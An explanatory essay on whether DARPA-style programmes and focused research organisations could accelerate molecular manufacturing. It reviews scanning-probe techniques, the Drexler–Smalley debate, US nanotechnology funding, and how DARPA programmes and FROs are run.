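# Can focused research organisations and DARPA-style programmes speed up nanotechnology? The evidence, and the comparison with quantum computing

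## What is molecular manufacturing, and which ways of organising research are being compared?

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making things in which machines guide molecules into place so that every atom of the product sits where the design says. In his book *Nanosystems* (1992), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea and argued that it would make products quickly, cheaply and on a large scale. Laboratories can now do small parts of this, a few atoms at a time. Nobody is close to making everyday objects this way, and scientists disagree about whether anyone ever will.

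Some people who think molecular manufacturing is achievable blame its slow progress on how research is funded. They say academic grants reward papers by small groups, while this work needs years of engineering by a full-time team. They would prefer programmes like those run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), or focused research organisations, which are temporary non-profits with a single technical job. A simpler explanation for the slow progress is that the physics and chemistry are hard, however the research is organised. Quantum computing is the obvious comparison because it also depends on controlling matter at the smallest scales and has drawn on government laboratories, large companies and freely posted papers.

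### The broad and the narrow sense of "nanotechnology"

Most nanotechnology is unrelated to molecular manufacturing. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About Nanotechnology* gives the official US definition, which covers understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a scale at which a material's strength, colour or reactivity can change. The National Science Foundation accordingly counts carbon-fibre tennis rackets, water purification systems and solar panels as nanotechnology. Hardly any of these products require placing individual atoms in chosen positions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that briefly studied the field, noted that the 2015 US budget gave the Initiative more than $1.5 billion, but that no focused effort was aimed at molecular manufacturing. A large nanotechnology budget is therefore not evidence that anyone has tried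 to develop molecular manufacturing.

Molecular manufacturing is narrower than nanotechnology as a whole because it requires programmable control. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a roadmap by researchers from universities, companies and US national laboratories, defines atomically precise manufacturing as making atomically precise structures "under programmable control". Growing salt crystals or carbon nanotubes doesn't meet this definition. A salt crystal's atoms are in perfect order, for example, but nobody can program the crystal's growth to produce a gear.

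Drexler's targets for the full vision of molecular manufacturing, as listed by Open Philanthropy, include positioning reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres, performing more than a million operations per second with each device, and assembling a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation placed one atom, finishing in that time would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working in parallel at a million operations per second. To explain where so many devices would come from, Drexler says that molecular factories could build more factories.

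Congress asked the US National Academies to judge whether molecular manufacturing is feasible, but the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) gave no firm answer. Its committee accepted that Drexler's arguments rest on established science. But the arguments concern machines that nobody has the tools to build, and the committee concluded that the attainable speeds, error rates and energy efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Experiments since then have shown that some of the individual reactions work, but have provided little evidence about speed or scale.

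### How to see, remove and place an atom

The basic instrument is the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which has a needle that ideally ends in a single atom. When an operator brings the needle to within a few atomic diameters of a surface and applies a small voltage, a current of electrons crosses the gap. As NIST's *Scanning Tunneling Microscope Introduction* explains, this current rises very steeply as the gap narrows. A control circuit can therefore hold the current steady by moving the needle up and down as it sweeps across the surface, and the record of those movements maps the surface atom by atom.

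Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built the first scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1981. Nine years later, according to IBM's *The scanning tunneling microscope*, two of the company's scientists used an STM to arrange xenon atoms into the letters "IBM". This showed that the microscope could position atoms, but the method was poorly suited to building things because xenon barely sticks to the metal underneath and stays in place only in extreme cold.

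Hydrogen lithography works with much stronger bonds. Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois developed it in the early 1990s, and it goes like this:

1. Coat a clean silicon crystal with a single layer of hydrogen atoms, which makes the surface unreactive.
2. Hold the STM needle over a chosen hydrogen atom and send in electrons, typically at about 3 volts, until the atom comes loose. The bare silicon atom left behind has a spare, highly reactive bond.
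3. Let in a gas such as phosphine, whose molecules contain phosphorus. They attach only where hydrogen is missing.
4. Grow more silicon over the top to bury the phosphorus atoms in place.

Physicists have used this method to make single-atom transistors and qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, but it is very slow. In Schofield, Fisher and colleagues' *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), Lyding estimates that an STM can write at up to about 1,000 nanometres per second, and that the light-based machines that print computer chips are about 100 billion times faster. Chemistry also limits the method, because the gas molecules arrive in random orientations and only a few kinds, including those that supply phosphorus and arsenic, have so far allowed atoms to be placed exactly.

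Mechanosynthesis uses no gas. It forms or breaks a chosen chemical bond by mechanically bringing a reactive molecule to a chosen site, and the motion itself drives the reaction. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies. The researchers lined up a reactive carbon-tipped molecule with one hydrogen atom on a silicon surface, set the voltage to zero and closed the gap. The hydrogen's energy is about 2 electronvolts lower on the carbon than on the silicon, a large difference for a chemical bond, but at a distance an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps it on the silicon. As the gap closes, the barrier shrinks and then disappears, so the hydrogen moves to the carbon even close to absolute zero. The transfer happened in 27 of 28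 trials.

Construction requires adding atoms as well as removing them, and in May 2026 the same company reported adding them. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, then adding more carbon on top of some of them. The researchers first used hydrogen lithography to open up the sites, so the two techniques complement each other more than they compete.

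### Two routes to the same goal

All of that belongs to what people in the field call the hard route, in which a probe places atoms or small molecules on a solid surface. The soft route starts from biology. Chemists design DNA strands or proteins that fold and stick together in solution to form a planned shape, and random thermal motion drives the assembly.

The 2007 roadmap from Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute compared the two routes and found the soft route far ahead on quantity. By its rough figures, a typical probe-built product had about a hundred atoms and a laboratory run made one copy, while a DNA structure had about a million atoms and a run made a hundred billion copies. But folded biological polymers are only about as stiff as epoxy resin, and many fall apart when heated, so the hope is to use them as scaffolding or as first-generation machinery for making something tougher.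 The roadmap therefore treats the routes as complementary.

Experts disagree about which approach to back. Open Philanthropy found that Drexler and the physicist Richard Jones favoured the soft approach, while another physicist, Philip Moriarty, was more enthusiastic about the hard one. But Jones doubted that soft machines could ever build the hard ones Drexler ultimately wants.

Errors are a problem for both self-assembly and probes. The National Research Council pointed out that simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the yield of perfect objects falls towards zero as the number of parts grows. Errors also compound with probes. If each step succeeded 27 times in 28, a run of twenty steps would be free of errors only about half the time, though a probe operator can at least inspect the work after each step.

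### Four ways of paying for the work

The argument over how to organise research is mainly about who sets the goal and who is bound by it. In the table, a milestone is a result that the funder and team agree in advance should be reached by a set date, and further funding depends on reaching it.

| | Who chooses the goal | Who does the work | How long it lasts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
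| Investigator grant | An academic proposes it; peer reviewers pick among proposals | A professor with students and junior researchers | A few years, with a fresh application for more | New knowledge, mostly in the form of papers |
| DARPA-style programme | A programme manager at the funding agency | Teams under contract, from universities, companies or government laboratories | A fixed term, which the manager can cut short | Milestones on the way to one technical goal |
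| Focused research organisation (FRO) | The founders and their funder, before work starts | Full-time staff of one non-profit, run like a start-up | A fixed number of years | A tool, dataset or method that other people can use |
| Company laboratory | The company's owners and managers | Employees | As long as the owners keep paying | Something that earns money or gives the company a technical lead |

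The FRO is the newest of these. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu 2023), a piece for the Federation of American Scientists, describes it as a way to fill a gap left by universities, which do not reward medium-sized teams for work that may yield no papers, and companies, which do not pay for things they would have to give away.

Real projects combine these arrangements. A programme manager can hire a company, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, inspired by DARPA and its American offshoots, planned to fund FROs. Government laboratories are a fifth arrangement and are important in quantum computing.

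The main techniques of the hard route came from different kinds of organisation. The STM came from a company laboratory. Hydrogen lithography came from a university group with a grant from the US Office of Naval Research, and the 1994 paper that introduced it has five authors. The 2026 carbon paper has 47, all at one company. Small academic groups have therefore produced at least one of the field's central tools, and anyone making a strong case against grants has to account for that.

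### The diagnosis and the remedy

People who call for a DARPA-style programme or an FRO in nanotechnology usually claim both that the way research is organised is what holds the field back and that these forms of organisation would remove the obstacle. Either claim could be true without the other, and different evidence bears on each.

Evidence for the diagnosis would be useful work that competent people could describe but nobody would fund. *Productive Nanosystems* made a similar complaint in 2007, saying that industry can seldom afford such long and risky research and calling for government and philanthropic money. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, an online essay, adds that academia seems uninterested in the vision and that long time horizons deter venture capitalists and big companies. Jones, however, told Open Philanthropy that progress has been slow mainly because the science is difficult,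 though he granted that ambitious and uncertain projects struggle to get funding. If Jones is right, well-funded dedicated teams should get stuck in much the same places as everyone else.

FROs might not speed up molecular manufacturing even if poor organisation is what has held it back. Wu says FROs are for well-defined challenges, but Drexler, according to Open Philanthropy, attributes the lack of progress to disagreement over whether molecular manufacturing is feasible and how to achieve it. That is in a sense an organisational problem, but a fixed-term team with milestones is poorly suited to solving it, because the team could spend its whole term on the wrong approach. The National Research Council also thought the best research paths were unpredictable, and it recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations, which is closer to an ordinary grant than to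 a crash programme.

Even if the chemistry is the main obstacle, forty full-time people might still overcome it faster than three doctoral students.

### What "speed up" could mean

"Faster" can mean at least three things: the same discovery arrives earlier, it arrives on the same date for less money, or the programme produces work that would otherwise never have happened. In a study of Austrian support for company research, WIFO (2004) separates the first, "acceleration additionality", from the third, "project additionality". The difference is large in practice, because a programme that brings a result forward by six months can be credited only with those six months, however important the result.

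To measure any of these, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without the programme. *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024), a Frontier Economics report for Britain's main research funder, explains that this can't be observed and has to be estimated. A UK government review of evaluation methods adds that the effects of research often appear long after the spending, and finds no single method that solves the problem. Where a funder makes hundreds of similar awards, evaluators can compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. Molecular manufacturing has had only a handful of serious efforts, and the people behind them chose their teams and problems because they looked promising, so most of the evidence has to come from case histories.

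Hydrogen lithography shows how hard it is to estimate how much a grant sped up research. The Navy grant paid for the technique's development, but Lyding writes that before the Illinois work began, researchers at NIST, Bell Laboratories and IBM were already doing experiments that could have led to the same technique. The grant may have brought it forward by a decade, or by only a year.

It is also unclear whether a full-time team would have produced the STM sooner. By 1971, Russell Young at the US National Bureau of Standards had built a forerunner that already combined the tunnelling current with a scanning needle. By NIST's account, the main remaining task was to isolate the instrument better from vibration. Binnig and Rohrer managed this ten years later, after 27 months of development. A full-time team at the Bureau might have had a working STM by 1975, or it might have spent the money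 and failed.

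## Has academic work on molecular manufacturing stalled, and if so why?

Work on building a molecular factory has stalled, though research into the parts it would need has continued. Since the 1980s academic groups have learned to fold DNA into planned shapes, design new proteins and synthesise molecules that rotate when light strikes them. Nobody has combined such parts into a machine that builds other objects from a plan specifying where each atom goes. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023), which came out of a workshop of people still working on the problem, acknowledges that manufacturing by positioning individual atoms "remains unrealized several decades later". This admission carries some weight because Drexler co-founded Foresight to promote the technology.

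### From Feynman's talk to a $47 billion initiative

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at Caltech, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", in which he imagined factories building smaller factories until the smallest could arrange atoms. Few people followed it up. Drexler reached a similar idea from biology. In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he argued that anyone who learned to design proteins could use them to build devices to atomic specifications. *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the idea to the public and warned about self-replicating machines. *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his MIT doctoral thesis, supplied the calculations.

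Use of the word "nanotechnology" grew faster than the technology itself. In *Nanotechnology* (2024), a primer for policymakers, J. Storrs Hall, a long-standing advocate of molecular manufacturing, reports that the word's share of printed English rose from one word in every billion in 1985 to 1,357 by 2005. President Clinton quoted Feynman on putting atoms where we want them when he announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at Caltech in 2000. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, argued that lawmakers who voted for the money had Drexler's factories in mind rather than stain-resistant trousers.

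They mostly got materials, medicine and electronics. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) puts the Initiative's total since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including the amount requested for 2026, and sorts recent spending into five categories:

| Category | 2024 spending ($ million) | 2026 request ($ million) |
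|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | 1,060 | 717 |
| Applications, devices and systems | 857 | 496 |
| Research infrastructure and instruments | 251 | 212 |
| Education and workforce | 27 | 9 |
| Responsible development | 54 | 16 |
| Total | 2,248 | 1,449 |

About a third of the 2024 money went through the National Institutes of Health for biomedical work. The small-business projects that agencies backed in 2023 included anti-fog coatings for spacesuit helmets, paper water filters containing silver particles, and greenhouse glass that improves crop yields.

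Molecular manufacturing is not one of the five categories, so there is no official figure for its share. Agencies have run a few programmes aimed at atomic precision, but these were small compared with the total. A programme costing $10 million a year would have been less than half of one per cent of the 2024 total.

The $47 billion is the sum of what separate agencies say they spent on nanotechnology, not a single fund that someone diverted. The Initiative awards no grants itself. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's outside review of the Initiative, found that agencies counted their spending inconsistently. Much of the money probably paid for chemistry and materials science that the same agencies would have funded anyway under another name.

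### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known attack on Drexler's idea came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules and who campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to work. To control a chemical reaction, the assembler would have to hold both the atom it was adding and the atoms nearby, which would take several fingers in a space about a nanometre across. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too big to fit. And an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

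Drexler answered with an open letter. *Chemical & Engineering News* published the resulting exchange in December 2003 as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by the magazine's editor, Baum (2003). Drexler said that no proposal had ever included such fingers. The machine would bring a whole reactive molecule to the right place, and most of the molecule's atoms would not need to be held because they would stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes already work without fingers, as do ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells.

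Smalley argued that if the assembler used something like enzymes, it would need water, and so could never make silicon, steel or anything else that living things can't make. He also asked how the assembler would detect and replace a damaged tool.

Drexler said that the factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would carry the molecules and keep them apart until they were meant to react, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Pressing them together in the right orientation would make the intended reaction more likely. He saw errors and broken parts as problems for systems engineering, which deals with them through redundancy.

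Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the outcome depends on how all the atoms move during the reaction and the arm controls only a few of those movements. The reactions that worked reliably would therefore make "a very, very short list".

More than two decades later, the objection about stickiness has held up better than the one about fat fingers, which fails because it is aimed at a design nobody proposed. The 2023 Foresight workshop reported that a tool working in a vacuum must grip a building block hard enough to pull it from its store, yet loosely enough to release it at its destination. Many participants preferred designs that avoid this problem by delivering the blocks in liquid.

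Smalley overstated the need for water. *A Matter of Size* pointed out in 2006 that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment. CBN Nano Technologies' hydrogen transfers needed neither water nor an enzyme, and they show that for at least one reaction, pushing the right molecules together does give the right product. But moving a single hydrogen atom is about as simple as chemistry gets. Even counting the carbon placements of 2026, the list of reactions that work on demand is still very short.

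Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the letters between Drexler and Smalley had settled whether molecular manufacturing is feasible, but the exchange still affected official opinion. Britain's Royal Society dismissed the idea in two pages of a 2004 report, and the letters were among the few sources it cited on the subject.

### The 2006 review and the 2007 roadmap

Drexler's last letter called for an independent scientific review. Congress had already been moving towards one, but it eventually asked the National Research Council a narrower question, which was whether molecular self-assembly could be used to make materials and devices. The committee concluded that it could be used for both, since companies already use it to make membranes and simple medical sensors. The committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether a manufacturing system could build complex objects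 with molecular precision.

The committee was fairly encouraging about tools that pattern surfaces. The early hydrogen lithography experiments suggested there was "no fundamental physical barrier" to working at the scale of atoms. If the smallest features in factory-made chips kept halving in size every five years, industry would reach that scale in about 40 years, or around 2046. The committee didn't present this as a forecast, and warned that ordinary silicon transistors would stop working before they got that small.

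The committee gave no firm answer on molecular manufacturing itself. It remarked that Drexler's questions lay outside the mainstream of both science, which seeks new knowledge, and engineering, which mostly designs things that people can build fairly soon. Reviewers looking for a discovery and reviewers looking for a working device could therefore both reasonably reject a grant proposal on these questions.

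A year later, Battelle and Foresight published a roadmap meant to supply the missing engineering plan. It recommended developing the soft and hard routes side by side, with useful products at intermediate stages. For the soft route, it proposed using frameworks of folded DNA to hold proteins and other components in chosen positions. For the hard route, it proposed improving probe tips and growing crystals on surfaces patterned atom by atom.

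In one of the accompanying working papers, John Randall of the Texas company Zyvex argued that the main difficulty was now the tip rather than its positioning. Microscopes could already put a tip in the right place, but nobody had an atomically precise one that could pick up a molecule in the right orientation and reliably attach it to the target. Randall therefore wanted to set mechanosynthesis aside for the time being.

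The papers that the Foresight Institute (2007) published with the roadmap include at least 14 on fabrication methods alone, ranging from diamond-like structures to proteins and ceramics. They surveyed the possibilities well, but a funder would have struggled to find one machine that the contributors agreed should be built. The 2023 workshop ended similarly, with six proposed architectures.

### What academic groups built in the meantime

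Academic chemists and physicists made substantial progress on individual parts during these years. By the time of the 2006 review, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues had used an STM to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, and physicists in Australia had used hydrogen lithography to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon.

Also in 2006, Paul Rothemund of Caltech introduced DNA origami in a single-author paper. He started with a long single strand of viral DNA and added more than 200 short strands, each designed to stick to two or more particular stretches of the long one and pull them together. When he heated and then cooled the mixture, the DNA folded itself into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across, including smiling faces.

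Molecular machines advanced as well. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecules with parts that move in controlled ways, such as rings that slide along an axle and a light-driven rotor that turns in one direction. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a machine closer to an assembler, in which a molecular ring travels along a track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them. A ribosome does the same job far faster and can follow instructions of almost any length, whereas changing the product of Leigh's machine means synthesising a new track.

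Protein design, on which Drexler's 1981 paper depended, may be the clearest success. David Baker of the University of Washington received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In 2025 his group reported enzymes, designed from scratch by computer, that break a common type of chemical bond using the same arrangement of reactive groups as many natural enzymes. Smalley had told Drexler that an assembler would need a tool "very much like an enzyme". Researchers can now design some of those tools, but the designed enzymes work in water and nobody has mounted one on an arm to build things.

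Newer work supported by the Initiative's agencies includes a flat polymer whose molecules interlock like chainmail, with 100 trillion mechanical links per square centimetre. The National Science and Technology Council also highlights metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal ions. Their developers won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and chemists have made more than 100,000 kinds. The designed atomic order in these materials is impressive, but the pattern repeats throughout the crystal, while a molecular factory would need different parts in different places.

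So "stalled" fairly describes systems integration, the work of making separate parts operate together as one machine, but not the chemistry. The 2023 workshop still listed early design questions as open, including how its proposed machines would detect errors, which step would limit their speed and whether they could make moving parts at all.

### Three explanations

Drexler gave the organisational explanation in the exchange with Smalley, writing that molecular manufacturing is a systems-engineering goal and so "cannot be achieved by a collection of uncoordinated science projects". Adam Marblestone and colleagues made much the same case for science in general in a 2022 article in *Nature*, arguing that some projects need closer coordination than a loose consortium of laboratories provides. Marblestone co-chaired the 2023 workshop and runs Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up focused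 research organisations.

A proposed "molecular printer" is the best example I know of in this field that fits the argument. Its building blocks are spiroligomers, short rigid molecules whose shape chemists can design. The 2006 review had already singled out molecules of this type as promising components. The printer would work as follows:

1. A liquid carrying many copies of one block flows past a probe tip until a block attaches itself to the tip.
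2. The probe moves the block to its place in the structure and holds it there until it bonds.
3. The probe pulls away, leaving the block behind.
4. A voltage releases the leftover connector from the tip, and liquid carrying the next type of block flows in.

The 2023 Foresight Institute report refers readers to a 2007 publication by Christian Schafmeister, a chemist at Temple University, for details of the printer. After 16 years the design was still a proposal. Building it would take chemists, microscope specialists and engineers who handle tiny flows of liquid, and they might work for years before they had much to publish. Academic careers discourage projects like this. But the example doesn't prove that career incentives were the reason, because experts may also have left the printer alone if they doubted it would work.

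The Initiative funded large organisations as well as small groups. By 2006 it had helped to establish five Department of Energy research centres and a network of shared facilities on 13 university campuses. These provide instruments and expertise to visiting researchers, who each bring a different project. The latest outside review, the National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025), recommends sustaining and expanding that infrastructure. Large organisations therefore existed, but nobody gave them the job of building a molecular factory. Universities can take part in huge engineering projects, as they do in particle physics, but particle physicists generally agree on which machine to build before they apply for funding.

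Hall blames politics, and argues in the primer that a "political dogfight for funding" stretched the word "nanotechnology" until it meant almost nothing. Hall's example is a 2024 paper that uses "nanobot" 165 times for what are essentially chemically coated particles carrying a radioactive cancer treatment. Drexler likewise complained in 2003 that American progress had been held back by the "dangerous illusion" that molecular manufacturing was infeasible.

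There is some evidence of a motive. Smalley was a leading advocate of the national programme and, according to Baum, believed that talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for it. Discrediting self-replicating machines would have helped to protect the programme's budget. That doesn't make Smalley's chemistry wrong, and a change in the meaning of a word doesn't show that agencies rejected good proposals. A political dispute in Washington is also unlikely to explain why Japan and the European Union, which were each spending about as much on nanotechnology as the United States in the mid-2000s, failed to build a molecular factory too.

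Smalley and Richard Jones offer the simplest explanation, that the science is hard. Jones's book *Soft Machines* (2004) argues that engineers can't just shrink familiar machinery, because at the nanometre scale everything shakes constantly and surfaces stick together. Living cells work because their machinery is floppy and makes use of the shaking. Philip Moriarty, who is much more sympathetic to the rigid approach, told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would probably be feasible only with a limited range of materials.

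The choices of people who want to succeed support this view. Most designs from the 2023 workshop use blocks a few nanometres wide instead of single atoms, because chemists can tailor how a block reacts but can't alter the reactivity of an atom. Blocks also need less exact positioning, so the machine could run at room temperature. Drexler's plans have moved in a similar direction. At a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) described self-assembled devices that position catalysts while liquid delivers the building blocks. These devices are very different from a factory full of diamond gears, but this wasn't a change of mind, because Drexler had already suggested in 2003 that such machines could be an early stage.

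I think technical difficulty explains more of the delay than politics does, and the way research is organised probably explains the lack of attempts to combine the parts. These causes can reinforce each other, because hard chemistry adds to the disagreement over which route to take, and that disagreement makes a large team difficult to justify. Even Jones thought money would help, estimating that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That is about $15 million a year, less than one per cent of what the Initiative spent in 2024.

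### What would tell the explanations apart

Slow progress is consistent with all three explanations, so it can't show which is right. A better test would be to fund a full-time team for about ten years and record how many different reactions it can perform on demand, how often each one succeeds and how long a sequence it can complete without an error. If organisation was the main obstacle, the team should add new reactions steadily, and perhaps faster as its tools improve. If the chemistry is the obstacle, it should add a few easy reactions and then slow down, even with good staff and secure funding. The cause of any slowdown would also matter, because more engineers could fix vibration or slow software, whereas a tip that kept forming the wrong bond would support Smalley's argument.

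A funder could test the political explanation by offering ordinary academic grants specifically for molecular manufacturing. If small university groups then advanced quickly, the problem would have been access to money, and there would be little need for a new kind of organisation. A better test would fund academic groups and a full-time team at the same time, with similar budgets and the same list of reactions to work on. A single successful team would leave some doubt, since its founders might have picked an easier problem or hired unusually good people.

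## How do a DARPA-style programme and a focused research organisation work?

A DARPA-style programme and a focused research organisation (FRO) differ mainly in what happens when an approach fails. A DARPA manager funds several teams and can drop one and give its money to another. An FRO has only one team, which has to find a new approach itself or close early.

### A DARPA programme from hiring to hand-over

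The Eisenhower administration created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The agency has no laboratories of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) reports about 100 programme managers and a budget of roughly $3 billion a year, or some $30 million per manager.

A programme starts with a person who wants to run it. DARPA hires its managers from universities, companies and government laboratories, usually for three to five years, and prints the leaving date on their ID badges. Ranka (2019), in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, describes arriving from a research laboratory with hardly any management experience, three weeks after an interview with the director. Once hired, managers still have to win approval for their programme ideas, which can take from a few weeks to years.

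Short terms make managers hurry. In an account of its own methods, DARPA (2016) also sees an advantage in losing institutional memory, because veterans may remember that something failed and not notice that new tools have since made it possible. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service worry that newcomers repeat old work, and that managers who recruit their own successors keep drawing on the same circle of researchers.

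Four years is enough for at most one stage of work on molecular manufacturing. *The DARPA Model* points out that DARPA can fund several generations of programmes in an area that is going well. However, each generation needs a new manager who wants to run it. DARPA says that work its office directors would like to support doesn't happen if nobody comes forward to manage it.

Before proposing a full programme, a manager often pays for "seedlings", which are quick studies meant to move an idea, in Ranka's words, "from disbelief to doubt". Then come eight questions that George Heilmeier, an engineer whose early work helped lead to liquid crystal displays, drew up while running the agency from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* gives the official wording, which comes to this:

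1. What do you want to do, in plain language?
2. How do people do it today, and what holds them back?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who will care if it does?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

ARPA-H (2024), the health agency modelled on DARPA, adds a question about making the results affordable and accessible to everyone. Ranka says the questions can expose a programme that nobody has thought through, but answering them well doesn't make success likely. Another former manager, Steven Buchsbaum, told The Learning Agency that the questions are a "useful conversation starter".

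A proposal to extend mechanosynthesis could answer several of these questions well. The current limits are clear, and the tests could count how many reactions a machine performs reliably. "Who will care?" is harder to answer. Chemists would care about a machine that could place a thousand carbon atoms, but an army or a chip maker would ask what the resulting structure does better than an ordinary part.

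The manager defends the proposal first within one of the agency's technical offices and then before an agency-wide council, and the director and deputy director decide. DARPA managers may consult peer reviewers but don't have to, whereas managers at the National Science Foundation must use review panels and generally follow their rankings. DARPA gives the example of an engineer who promised armour that would make military vehicles five times as likely to survive a bomb. Outside experts recommended rejecting the idea, but DARPA funded it, and survivability rose tenfold. One example isn't enough to tell how often overruling the experts succeeds.

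After approval, the manager publishes a call for proposals with a numerical target. For example, a 2016 call for an experimental spaceplane specified a booster that could carry more than 900 pounds into orbit ten times in ten days. The target leaves the design open, so teams with quite different ideas can compete. Ranka advises managers to work out at least one plausible solution themselves, to check that the target is achievable, but never to restrict the programme to that solution.

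DARPA takes about a month to write a call for proposals and gives applicants 45 to 60 days to respond. Evaluation takes two months and contracting another three. Ranka puts the total at about six months, although these steps add up to nearly eight, and either is fast for a government. Since 1989 Congress has let DARPA sign contracts that bypass most procurement rules, which makes it easier to hire small firms that have never worked for the government.

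The teams, which DARPA calls "performers", then start work, and the manager visits them, compares their results and moves money between them. A manager who has championed an idea for years may be biased about whether it has worked, so some programmes bring in separate testers. One current example is the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which aims to establish whether any design for a quantum computer can deliver more value than it costs by 2033, according to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026). Companies must describe a machine, then a plan for building it, including the risks and the prototypes that would reduce them. In the last stage, ExecutiveGov reports, an independent team assesses whether the machine can be built and will operate as designed.

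When DARPA called for new entrants in 2026, Quantum Computing Report counted 20 companies that had been evaluated, 11 that had reached the second stage and two in the third. Those two came through an earlier pilot programme, so they don't show how many of the others will get that far. DARPA has no quota of winners. It thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed, but accepts that none may.

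Most programmes can cancel a team's contract when it misses its milestones. In 2015 DARPA stopped developing a cheap satellite launcher called ALASA after tests showed that its fuel was dangerously volatile. Commercial rockets were also getting cheaper, so the launcher would have been less valuable even if the fuel had worked. Failure doesn't necessarily harm a manager's reputation. Both flights of DARPA's hypersonic glider ended after about nine minutes of a planned thirty, yet the agency named the glider's manager its Programme Manager of the Year.

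The last step is to hand the technology to somebody who will use it. Ranka estimates that only five or ten programmes in a hundred meet their goals and reach users. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to calculate a success rate for 150 programmes completed between 2010 and 2014, but DARPA's records were too inconsistent (*Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, 2015). Its closer study of ten of these programmes suggested that the most important factors in getting technology to users were military or commercial demand and a link to an area of lasting interest to DARPA, both of which were generally visible at the outset.

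GAO also found that DARPA treated the hand-over of technology as a secondary priority. In its own account, published a year later, DARPA called hand-over an essential element of every programme. One manager quoted there says it can take five or ten years, by which time the person responsible will usually have left.

### An FRO from bottleneck to closure

The idea of the FRO came from two neuroscientists. Sam Rodriques described it in the last chapter of a 2019 doctoral thesis at MIT, and Adam Marblestone then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found similar gaps. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) proposed that the US government set up 16 FROs for about $1 billion, and listed nanofabrication among the suitable areas. Their 2022 article in *Nature* proposed FROs for small and medium-sized projects.

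Rodriques and Marblestone thought that DARPA was no better suited to such projects than universities or companies. Its performers are mostly university laboratories and companies, which keep their own incentives. A professor on a DARPA contract still needs papers and a company still needs products, and one outside manager has limited power to make them act as a team. An FRO would put everyone in one building with one employer. They named a precedent in quantum research, the five centres that Congress had funded at $25 million a year each. But those centres sit inside national laboratories, and the pair wanted FROs to be independent of such institutions.

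An FRO starts from a bottleneck, meaning a missing tool, dataset or method that holds up many researchers. E11 Bio, for instance, is trying to make it a hundred times cheaper to map the wiring of a brain. Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick, who founded the FRO incubator Convergent Research, estimate in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025) that science has perhaps 100 to 200 such bottlenecks. The precise microscope tip that John Randall wanted in 2007 looks like one, because many groups could use it but a student who spent five years perfecting it might have only one paper to show for it.

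The 2020 proposal would have given each FRO $25–75 million over five to seven years. In practice, Convergent has looked for projects needing $20–50 million, three to seven years and 10 to 30 full-time staff. An FRO in the middle of those ranges, with 20 people and $35 million for five years, could spend $350,000 per person per year on salaries and equipment combined. A chief executive or chief technologist runs an FRO, with professors as outside advisers.

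Marblestone and Gamick had worried that good scientists would refuse to give up academic freedom, but they report that recruitment has mostly gone well. Management has been more of a problem, because graduate school doesn't teach people to make expensive decisions quickly or to release something before it feels perfect. Marblestone and Gamick now recommend executive coaches and technical leads with industry experience.

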